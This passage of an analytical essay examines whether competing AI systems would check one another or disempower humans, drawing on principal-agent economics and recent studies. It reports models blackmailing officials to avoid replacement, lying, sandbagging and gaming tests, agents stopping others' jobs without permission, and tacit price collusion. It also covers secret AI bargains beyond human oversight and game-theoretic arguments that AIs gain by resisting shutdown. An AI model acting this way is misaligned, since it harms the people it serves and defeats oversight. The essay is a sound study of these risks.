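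The growth of AI influence therefore depends on whether AI systems can keep what they gain. Hanson compared them to slaves, whose earnings above subsistence mostly went to their owners. Most of the wealth that AI produces could likewise go to the people who own the AI. He and Christiano agree that agency rents are the exception, because the owner can't collect gains she can't see. For an AI, this rent might be extra computing power that it uses for its own purposes. But an AI that its owner switches off after each task has no obvious way to save anything, and Carlier and Davidson suggest this could keep some kinds of system from ever becoming rich.

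They also note that rents tend to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, which is likely as AI improves. But AI agents may face more competition, because copying an AI is much easier than training another human expert. The employer can then choose the agent that needs the smallest rent. Nobody has yet measured which effect is stronger.

### How AI agents have treated their principals

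By 2023 there was some evidence of AI agents putting their own judgement above their principal's. A commenter on Hanson's post described an experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task.

Later tests found much worse conduct. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) reviews some of them. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in simulated settings where, for example, a model learned of a plan to replace it. In at least some cases, models from every developer blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Other studies found models that strategically lied to people, deliberately did badly on evaluations, or tried to work out whether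 they were being tested and behaved accordingly.

Gaming a test in this way is a clear case of a proxy failing to measure what it is meant to. Developers want to know how a model will behave in real use, but they can only measure how it behaves while they are observing it. A model that recognises a test can do well on it without behaving well in real use.

These experiments support one part of Christiano's argument, that AI systems can have goals that conflict with their principals' and can hide how they act on them. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work, because Anthropic's researchers arranged situations in which bad behaviour was the only way to succeed. They also don't show influence building up, since a model that blackmails a fictional executive gains no money or computing power by the end of the experiment.

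A proxy can also mislead when nobody cheats. For example, a manager who rewarded her team for raising OpenAI's count of AI workdays would get more agent hours but perhaps no more discoveries.

Rauba and colleagues think economists already have the right tools for analyzing systems in which one AI supervisor divides a job among other AIs and combines the results. The supervisor doesn't see everything its subordinates have read, can't interpret their internal calculations, and often gets an explanation that a subordinate wrote after making its decision. If the subordinates' goals also differ from the supervisor's, this is a principal-agent problem in which the principal and the agents are all AIs.

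Economists distinguish two kinds of hidden information. In moral hazard, an agent hides what it does after it is hired, like the worker in the sales campaign. In adverse selection, the agent hides what it is like before it is hired, much as a seller hides the faults of a bad used car. AI researchers have used the term "covert subversion" for a model that secretly works against its principal now, and "deferred subversion" for one that behaves well until it has gained trust. Rauba and colleagues argue that the first is moral hazard and the second is adverse selection. Christiano's influence-seeking systems mainly practice deferred subversion.

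The older terms are useful because economists have studied remedies for each. A principal can reduce moral hazard by monitoring the agent more closely or paying for results. She can reduce adverse selection by looking for a signal that would be too damaging for a bad agent to send. The seller of a good car can offer a warranty, which would ruin the seller of a bad one. It is harder to think of an equivalent for AI, because a system that plans to behave well until people depend on it can pass any test of good behaviour as easily as a trustworthy system can. Passing is therefore weak evidence of what it will do later.

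Paying for results also works only if the principal controls something the agent wants, as employers do when their workers need money. Rauba and colleagues reply that the economic model suits AIs even better than people, since developers explicitly train them to maximise an objective. But training a system with a reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue the reward. Several of the experiments they cite found goals that nobody had meant to instil, and people can't design good incentives for an agent without knowing what it wants.

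Close monitoring avoids that difficulty, but it takes a lot of work. Rauba and colleagues report that in January 2026 AI models could complete tasks that take a person about five hours, up from about 30 minutes a year earlier. By September, OpenAI's AI research intern could complete some much longer tasks. If checking the work takes as long as doing it, a person saves no time by delegating. An AI supervisor can read much faster than a person, but it can process only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose track of details in long documents. It is also an agent, so the person in charge still needs some reason to trust its reports.

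## Whether many AI systems check one another or fail together

Hanson expects a failed AI system to harm mostly the people who rely on it. This depends on other systems still working and on someone having both the means and a reason to stop a system that causes trouble.

### The case for mutual checks

Suppose the AI that keeps a builder's accounts starts paying false invoices to buy itself computing power. The builder can replace it, because several companies sell AI bookkeepers and compete for customers. His lender can have another company's AI audit his books. If the audit finds fraud, the police can investigate with AI as capable as the bookkeeper.

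Christiano describes an automated company that grows too clever for its owners and the law, and Hanson answers that capable police could deal with it. Human inspectors alone would probably be outmatched, but a government can buy the same models as the companies it regulates. As long as several developers stay within weeks or months of each other in capability, the government can buy models from a developer that isn't under investigation.

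The AIs don't have to be benevolent for this to work. A rival supplier earns money by exposing the bookkeeper's faults, whether or not it cares about the builder. People already use rivals to check work they can't judge themselves, as when they hire one lawyer to oppose another.

But the auditor has to notice the false invoices and gain more by reporting them than by taking a share. Some harms also fall outside every company's accounts, so no auditor looks for them.

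### Five checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose five AI checkers inspect bridge designs, and each misses 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss about ten faults in a million (0.1⁵).

Now suppose a fifth of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as an error in a textbook that all five learned from. Those faults, 2 per cent of the total, get past all five. The checkers' other misses are still independent and hardly ever coincide, so the group misses about 20,000 faults in a million. That is 2,000 times as many as before, even though each checker is as accurate as it was.

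| Number of checkers | All miss, if mistakes are independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.00% |

Adding more checkers of the same kind after the third catches almost no additional faults. Adding one that missed 10 per cent of faults independently of the others would cut the share missed by every checker from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

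Copies of one real model share far more of their mistakes than these checkers do. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of forecasting agents that ran on the same model. It averaged 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. In the bridge example it is only about 0.18. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth

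n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters, so ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4. A market of ten such agents got 67.6 per cent of questions right, no better than the 70.2 per cent that one agent managed alone.

Models from different suppliers might share fewer mistakes, but it is hard to say how many shared mistakes are too many. Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the answer depends on how often one would expect independent models to agree, and on which models and questions one compares. Two checkers may miss the same fault because they had similar training, or because the fault is very hard to find. The missed fault is dangerous either way, but buying the second checker from another company helps only if similar training was the cause.

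Using different models does not have to reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that for many tasks, there are a lot of equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. But no single organization has a reason to provide this variety. Each bank, for example, may do best with the most accurate model on the market, even if banks as a group would be safer with different ones.

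Similar systems can also fail together because they receive the same information. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that had all received the same warning kept avoiding the emptier road. Of 240 human participants, 129 had an average travel time under 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. People's habits varied more than the agents' did, which may have spread people across the roads.

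This kind of failure sometimes has a simple remedy. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents were given random numbers and had to divide their requests between services. With two of the models, groups did much better when each agent had a different number than when all nine had the same one, although the agents chose each service about equally often in both cases. An arbitrary difference can stop too many copies of a model from making the same choice, but it wouldn't correct an error that they had all learned.

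### How failures could spread

The five checkers miss the same fault without affecting one another. *What failure looks like* describes failures that spread from one system to another. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack creates conditions unlike those the AI systems were trained in, and a few systems fail. Their mistakes make conditions even more unfamiliar for other systems, which then fail too, and frightened people make things worse.

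For example, a flood closes a port, and automated fuel traders stop selling because prices are outside the range they have handled before. Delivery companies' planning systems then cancel routes for lack of fuel, and when deliveries don't arrive, hospitals' ordering systems order ten times what they need. Each system might have coped if the flood had been the only disruption.

Influence-seeking systems could all stop behaving well at once without planning it together, because a disaster that left people unable to replace them would remove every system's reason to behave well. Christiano thinks that, unlike an ordinary accident, such a catastrophe would leave people facing many capable systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

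He expects smaller failures first, such as an automated company that disappears with its investors' money. But if people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one, and so may not pay for expensive precautions against a large one.

Economies have survived correlated failures before. In 2008 many banks got into trouble together because they had made similar bets on house prices, and governments rescued the financial system. In Hanson's scenario, however, the rescuers would also depend on software, perhaps on the same models as the systems that had failed. That is a strong reason to keep some capacity that doesn't rely on those models, even if a cascade is unlikely.

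### When checking is nobody's job

AI systems that share a goal and work as intended may still fail to check one another. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 business tasks. The teams met business goals better but behaved less ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then tried to find out why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

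In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95 per cent brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the budget.

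In one experiment, either a single agent did the whole job or a project manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the proportion of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer who tests one copy of a model therefore can't predict from that test how safely a team of copies will behave.

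Psychologists call bystanders' tendency to leave an emergency to someone else "diffusion of responsibility". The AI teams behaved similarly. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to discover that it would miss sick patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. When the researchers adjusted for these differences, 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task disappeared. The differences explained the results of the news task less well.

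Group chats didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and for one coder to be responsible for meeting them and able to change any part of the program.

The failure of peer review is a reason to doubt that AI auditors will catch what other AIs miss. But every team in the study was made up of copies of one Claude model, all working for the same side. A lender's auditor is closer to the arrangement that worked, because it has a definite responsibility and a client who loses money if it misses something. It would still have trouble seeing everything the bookkeeper did, and Rauba and colleagues expect any AI that supervises other AIs to have this problem.

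### AIs that cooperate with one another

An auditor could also find the false invoices and keep quiet about them. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, argues that advanced AIs may be able to trust each other in ways that people can't.

Two AIs that make a secret bargain might be able to inspect each other's minds to see whether the other will keep it, whereas people have to guess. If their minds were too hard to read, the AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to verify. Or they could build a third AI together, each watching the construction, and let it represent them both. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people to be able to join these bargains, because people couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

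Under one definition, any number of copies that work towards the same end are parts of one AI. In that sense, a world with thousands of AI companies could end up with a single AI without any company overtaking the rest.

This argument depends on abilities that no AI is known to have. If AIs did learn to read each other's intentions, people would want to use the same methods to look for secret bargains, though they would need at least one AI they could trust to apply them. Each member of a conspiracy would also have a reason to expose it, since doing so might earn that AI more trust and more work. The more AIs a plot needs, and the more their goals differ, the more likely it is that one of them would gain more by reporting the plot than by joining it.

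AI agents have done harm together in real cases. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions a swarm of OpenAI's agents that hijacked a public wiki, even though their shared goal was to solve a security task. Because these agents had the same developer and goal, the incident is weak evidence about whether competing companies' AIs would cooperate.

### Collusion over prices

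Better evidence on that question comes from experiments in which AI agents set prices for rival firms. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers, whose products cost 1 each to make. At the competitive price of 1.33, each seller earns 0.08 a round. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each.

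Suppose the others respond to any cut by charging the competitive price for ever after, and let δ be how much a seller values next round's profit compared with this round's. Keeping the price high is then worth at least as much as the cut if

0.20/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.14/0.26 ≈ 0.54.

A reasonably patient seller therefore has no reason to start a price war, as long as it expects its rivals to retaliate.

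AI agents can collude without being told to. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 agents set prices for two firms over 300 rounds. The agents could communicate only through their prices, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, the agent charged more.

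Adding competitors often reduces collusion, as economists would expect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two patient agents kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure rose to 36 per cent with three agents, but fell to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Two agents also colluded less if one pursued only immediate profit or could see less of the market data. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

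Lee's results are less reassuring. Four sellers using Claude captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion, four using Google's Gemini captured 72 per cent, and two of each captured 92 per cent. Collusion nearly vanished when each seller used a model from a different company, but this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Across all the combinations, mixed markets were not clearly more competitive than uniform ones. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so better models may behave differently.

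How a seller sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they chose a price every round after seeing their rivals' past prices. Agents that worked from occasional summaries of their own profits moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. A regulator who tested the model without the seller's setup would miss this difference.

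In most of these simulations, no new seller can enter the market, and no court can punish anyone. They show that AI agents can collude without an agreement, but they can't show how often this will happen in real markets. Lee cites some real-world evidence from German towns with two competing petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

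Remedies that changed what the agents could earn worked better than instructions. On Garra's scale, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, a pair of agents began with prices at 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered prices to 0.24. Penalties that grew with the overcharging lowered them to 0.08, and a third seller that charged random prices pushed them below the competitive level. Garra ran only seven trials of each remedy, so the exact figures are uncertain. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran 90 trials of each set of rules. A written ban on collusion had no reliable effect, while enforced penalties cut severe collusion from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent.

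These results support Hanson's view that outside institutions can restrain capable agents, but they depend on an enforcer that is not part of the cartel. The simulated enforcers were simple programs with nothing to gain, whereas a government in Hanson's scenario would enforce its laws through AIs that might have something to gain.

### Harm that no system intends

Rivals don't always restrain each other, and sometimes the rivalry itself causes harm. The AI researcher Andrew Critch told several stories in which this happens in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means having many powerful actors instead of one.

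One of the stories begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can manage their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, increasingly trade with one another. They and factories whose robots can build almost anything form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One company develops a version of the software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all human workers, who retire on generous terms.

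People are delighted at first because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Each company roughly tries to produce as much as possible, but nobody can read its actual goals, which training has left in a huge network of numbers. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they need to follow the companies' activity. The companies' own boards can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people or just keeping them quiet. Courts can't help because they judge antitrust cases by harm to consumers, and consumers are paying low prices.

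Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the production web for basic needs, and its facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer need to please anyone. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until humans die out.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules have to loosen them or decline. Both versions end the same way, because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest carry on and he catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the same way, fixing or closing one company wouldn't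 stop the production web, because others would take over its part. He recommends building AIs that strongly prefer not to push people aside and reducing the pressure to compete.

Parts of the story are weak. Companies face laws other than antitrust, and a government can protect drinking water without proving that anyone paid too much. The companies also have goals their owners never chose, so the disaster is partly a failure of alignment. If each company's AI served its shareholders, it would support a common limit on using up the air they breathe. But Critch is right that checks between companies don't cover this sort of harm. A company wins a customer by exposing a rival's false invoice, but using less water than its rivals only raises its costs.

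Lee's pricing experiment produced a harmless example of a bad outcome that benefits nobody. When all four sellers used a small OpenAI model, each mostly tried to keep its price close to the others', and the average price drifted up to 2.62. Customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged, yet the sellers earned no more than they would have under ordinary competition.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

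Paliskara and colleagues tested what happens when agents working for different people compete for something those people share. Their 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes, and group orders and bookings. In each, they compared a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one for each person.

A group of 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their computing budget allowed. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all of them achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they couldn't. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

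Other agents were too forceful. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, although Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had better results overall, perhaps because an agent was setting priorities. In the group orders and bookings, an agent made a claim about a person without evidence in more than half of the Claude teams' runs.

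Different remedies worked for different tasks. For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first, and teams of four and eight with this lead did better than the single agent. At the clinic, where urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, clearer instructions raised Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent. Agents placing group orders often paid before reading their messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 45 per cent when rerun without the block. Letting only a lead agent pay made little difference.

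The researchers designed these scenarios to create conflict, and they relied on AI judges that nobody had checked against human judges to decide which claims were unsupported. A real laboratory that wasted most of its computing budget every night would change its system within a week. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how badly separate agents can do at first than of how an economy would work in the long run. People correct waste that hurts them, but they have much less reason to correct it when it hurts outsiders, as it does in Critch's story.

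Making one agent responsible for the whole system worked for both the sepsis program and the computing budget, but it is hard to extend to an economy. A laboratory can appoint a lead for sixteen agents, but only a government could appoint one for thousands of competing companies. An AI with enough authority to direct all those companies would also have no rival to check it.

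## Whether law and property would protect humans

Competing AI companies could have common laws even without a common manager. Hanson expects AI systems to need law and property to protect themselves from one another, and he expects people to benefit from the same rules. If he is right, the laws that protect an AI company's factories would also protect a retired teacher's savings in an economy run by machines.

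### The argument from shared rules

Suppose one AI company owns a mine and another owns a smelter. Each would gain by seizing the other's property, so without law both would have to pay for guards. Both are better off if a court punishes theft. The more strangers a company trades with, the more it needs such a court, because it can't guard against all of them.

The law could forbid all theft, or it could forbid theft from everyone except humans. The exception would cause problems for companies too, because they and humans have claims on each other's property. The smelter may have human shareholders, and the mining company may have lent money to a human landlord who offered her land as security. If courts stopped recognising what humans own, they would have to decide who got the shares, and the mining company might never recover its loan.

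The exception would also be risky for AIs, because once the courts had stripped one group of its property, they might do the same to another. Old AI models, for instance, might look like easy targets to new ones.

The AIs keep the general rule protecting property, and it covers people too, even if none of the AIs cares about them. People also start from a strong position because they and their institutions own all the land, chips and companies today. They might still lose part of their share through agency rents, the gains that AIs working for them keep for themselves, but nobody would simply take it.

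### What protects retired people

Defenders of this argument often compare humanity to retired people. A retired woman can live for thirty years on her savings and pension without producing anything anyone buys. Younger people are stronger and could take her house, but they hardly ever try. Most have never met her, and they pay the taxes that support her because otherwise they would have to break the law or emigrate.

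But retired people have protections that humanity might lack. Many workers have retired parents, and nearly all workers expect to retire one day, whereas an AI has no ageing parents and won't grow old in the same way. Retired people also vote. Humans might keep the vote, but it would protect them only while the state still carried out their wishes. The remaining protection is that a mass seizure of property is hard to organise, and AIs might find that easier than people do.

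A closer comparison is with people who have property but no vote. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship. American courts enforce their contracts, and few governments tax such groups so heavily that their property rights become worthless. This is encouraging, but governments hold back partly because they want foreigners' work and investment, so we can't infer from this example what would happen to a group that has nothing to offer.

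AIs could also ruin people without breaking any law, since sharing laws with AIs protects people only if they can afford to live under them. Suppose a government that depends on AI companies taxes all land at 8 per cent of its value a year. A factory that earns 20 per cent on its land can easily pay, but a retired couple whose house earns nothing must find the money every year or sell. Even though the courts enforce the tax equally, people may own very little land within a generation.

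### The hen's eggs and the city of mice

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could respect one another's property and ignore ours. Humans, for instance, never recognised the property rights of the dodo, and until fairly recently they often ignored those of people from other cultures. If you see a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn, you don't conclude that he would steal from you. An AI could likewise take land from people without other AIs thinking it untrustworthy.

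Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws put ordinary mice in charge. The mice make decisions by running over a board with options written on it. By law, they own most of the property, and the human residents have to obey them and use the property for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when this arrangement would end or what would replace it, but they are confident that the humans would soon hold almost all the real power.

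Comparing people to mice exaggerates how helpless people would be at first, because people, unlike mice, can read a contract, hire a lawyer and notice that someone has tampered with the board. The comparison becomes more accurate if AIs become so fast and capable that people can no longer follow what happens in court. Cases of human conquest are more worrying, because the people who lost their land could make agreements and argue for their rights. Cortés's local allies, for example, had treaties with the Spanish and still lost their independence.

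### When one seizure threatens everyone

One argument that property rights would protect humans is that taking one group's property makes every other group's less secure. Suppose AIs own 90 per cent of everything and people own the other 10 per cent. Taking the rest would raise the AIs' share to 100 per cent, but suppose the precedent also creates a probability p that they later lose everything in the same way. Their expected share would then be 100 × (1 − p) per cent. If p is above 10 per cent, this is less than the 90 per cent they already had, so they would do better not to take people's property.

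To deter the AIs, p would have to be above 50 per cent if people owned half of everything, but only above 1 per cent if they owned 1 per cent. A falling human share would therefore give AIs less reason to rob people. However, it would also make people easier to rob, and their 1 per cent might include land that AIs particularly want.

Much depends on whether AIs think the precedent could apply to them. If it covers only humans, p may be close to zero. It would be higher if the precedent covered any less capable owner, because each generation of AI would expect a better one to replace it. An old model would then have a reason to protect people, much as a worker who expects to retire has a reason to protect pensions. This works only if AIs care what happens to their property after they are out of date, and nobody knows whether they would.

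History suggests that the reply is partly right. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants from families of Jewish converts. It took everything its victims owned and used the money to find more victims. Anyone who had lent money to a merchant couldn't recover it once he was in prison, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. The seizures did make other people less secure, but they continued because the Inquisition kept the money while the harm was spread across the whole country. The king and the nobles could do little to stop it. Similarly, even if most AIs would lose from an attack on human property, a few powerful ones might gain enough to carry it out.

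### Ownership without command

People might also remain the legal owners of their property but no longer be able to use it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that owning capital would not protect people from disempowerment.

Suppose a woman owns a tenth of a shipping company run by AI. The company's AI writes the accounts, and her own AI summarises them. She can vote for new directors, but she needs AI advice to choose them, and AI systems would carry out their decisions. In American companies, the directors generally decide whether to pay a dividend. Directors today have some reason to pay one, since they may want to raise money from investors again. A company that will never need human investors could reinvest all its profits for ever. The woman could still live by selling some of her shares each year, but her stake would shrink.

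Many people today live well on investments that they don't understand or manage, but they depend on auditors to find missing money, judges to order its return and police to enforce the order. In Hanson's scenario, AIs do these jobs too, so property law can protect people from a dishonest company only if the AIs that enforce the law are still willing to act on people's behalf.

### Why humans and AIs might attack each other

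Salib and Goldstein start from the opposite worry, that law gives people rights against AIs but gives AIs none. They consider AIs with different goals from people's and roughly human capabilities, with a wide margin either way. People can control much weaker AIs anyway, and law would make no difference to AIs that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to themselves.

At present an AI is its owner's property. If it shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the owner has good reason to switch it off, and the courts and police would support that decision. The AI has good reason to resist because it can't pursue its goals once the owner has deleted it. Each side wants to disable the other permanently, since an enemy that is only partly defeated can strike back.

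Each pair in the table gives the humans' payoff first and the AIs' second. "Attack" includes shutting AIs down or retraining them, and anything AIs might do to stop people pursuing their own goals.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for people either way, and the same is true for the AIs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

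The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. They are based on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that attacking is better than being caught defending. Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A treaty wouldn't help either, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

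People could instead give AIs a right not to be deleted, while still making them work for people. Both sides would accept this only if AIs got more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting and people kept more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, people can give the AIs 1,500 and keep 3,500. But if the attack is worth 3,999, giving up even 1,000 leaves people with 2,999, so no bargain is possible. AIs would also doubt that people would respect such a right for long, because people would have to give something up and would get little in return.

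### How small trades change the game

A trade benefits both sides, unlike a right not to be deleted. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 from an honest trade. Without enforceable contracts, a cheat who takes the goods and gives nothing in return gains 5 and leaves the other side with nothing, so nobody trades. If a court makes cheats pay, cheating gains them only 2, so both sides prefer to trade honestly.

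Each trade gains each side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack can happen only once and ends all trade, whereas trades can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001.

| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans trade | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

AIs would need property rights as well as contract rights, or anyone could take what they earned. They would also need the right to sue people who damaged them, or people could threaten to destroy any AI that refused a bad bargain. Companies already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, because this could suddenly change the balance of power. They also would not give AIs broad privacy rights, because secrecy could hide such a change. They take no firm position on whether AIs should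 vote.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But these people could go on trading indefinitely, and it is uncertain whether humans and AIs could.

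Patience matters more than the article allows. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and think that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. This is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth

3/(1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20 per cent a year would do better to attack. Larger gains from each trade would relax this condition. But even a perfectly patient AI would prefer to attack if it expected only a thousand more useful trades, because they would bring it just 3,000.

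Peace also requires trust, because neither side wants to be trading when the other attacks. Let V be the value of lasting trade to each side, and q the probability that the other side will trade. Trading brings qV on average and attacking brings 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), so trading is better if

q > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

Each side has to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other will act peacefully if V is 6,000, but only just over 10 per cent sure if V is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs rights early, before they become dangerous. People could still dominate AIs at that stage, so giving up some of that power would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise.

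The model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, so it probably exaggerates the danger of immediate conflict in Hanson's world of many AIs. In that world, a firm could replace a faulty AI bookkeeper without starting a war, and other AIs might welcome the work. The model also omits the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares expect, in which AIs rob people and go on trading with each other.

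### What people would have to sell

Trade protects people only while they have something that AIs want. In Hanson's scenario, people add little by working, so they would mostly have to trade what they own. Salib and Goldstein admit that this would keep the peace only until the resources had changed hands. Renting land out instead of selling it doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that got rid of its landlord would still have the land and would no longer pay rent, whereas an AI that killed a worker would lose her work. People who live off their property, as retired people do, are in the same position as the landlord.

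Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable for longer than most people expect. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant who charges $300 to prepare a tax return. Alice could prepare her own return in half an hour, faster than Betty. But that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in preparing the return, because she gives up less than Alice does by spending time on it.

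For the same reason, an AI that wanted to discover as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to maintain its computers. Unlike Alice, it could copy itself, so its time would not be scarce. If it were short of chips, people would still be useful, because they can work without using any. But if it were short of energy, people would be using energy it needed. Salib and Goldstein write that it would then have an incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

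Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. Alice would never pay Betty more than $500 for the tax return. If Betty needed $600 to live on while she prepared it, no fee would suit them both. Similarly, people could do work worth buying and still be unable to live on what AIs would pay for it.

### Making conflict expensive

Even people with nothing to sell could make a war costly. Salib and Goldstein describe two sides with equal chances of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, half of the remaining 80, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent.

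The same reasoning is less comforting if the sides are unequal. Suppose AIs had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1 per cent of resources. They could expect to get about 98 per cent of the resources by fighting, so they would leave people at most about 2 per cent. That share might still give people a comfortable living in an enormous economy, but they would have lost nearly all their influence over it.

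To ensure that AIs have much to lose from conflict, Salib and Goldstein suggest building an off-switch for them, which would be useful even if it worked only some of the time. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, since AIs need those chips more than people do. But this system could go off by accident, or a blackmailer could take control of it.

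Salib and Goldstein also accept that rights could backfire. AIs that can own property could get rich and then buy the means to overpower everyone. Rights would also make it easier for AIs to gain influence, because an AI that now loses everything when its owner switches it off could begin to save. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as bans on improving themselves without human oversight, buying weapons or investing in political influence. Regulators could also make AIs keep records of how they used their computing power. An AI with money and property would have something to lose by breaking these rules, but someone would still have to detect the violation.

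### How law is coping now

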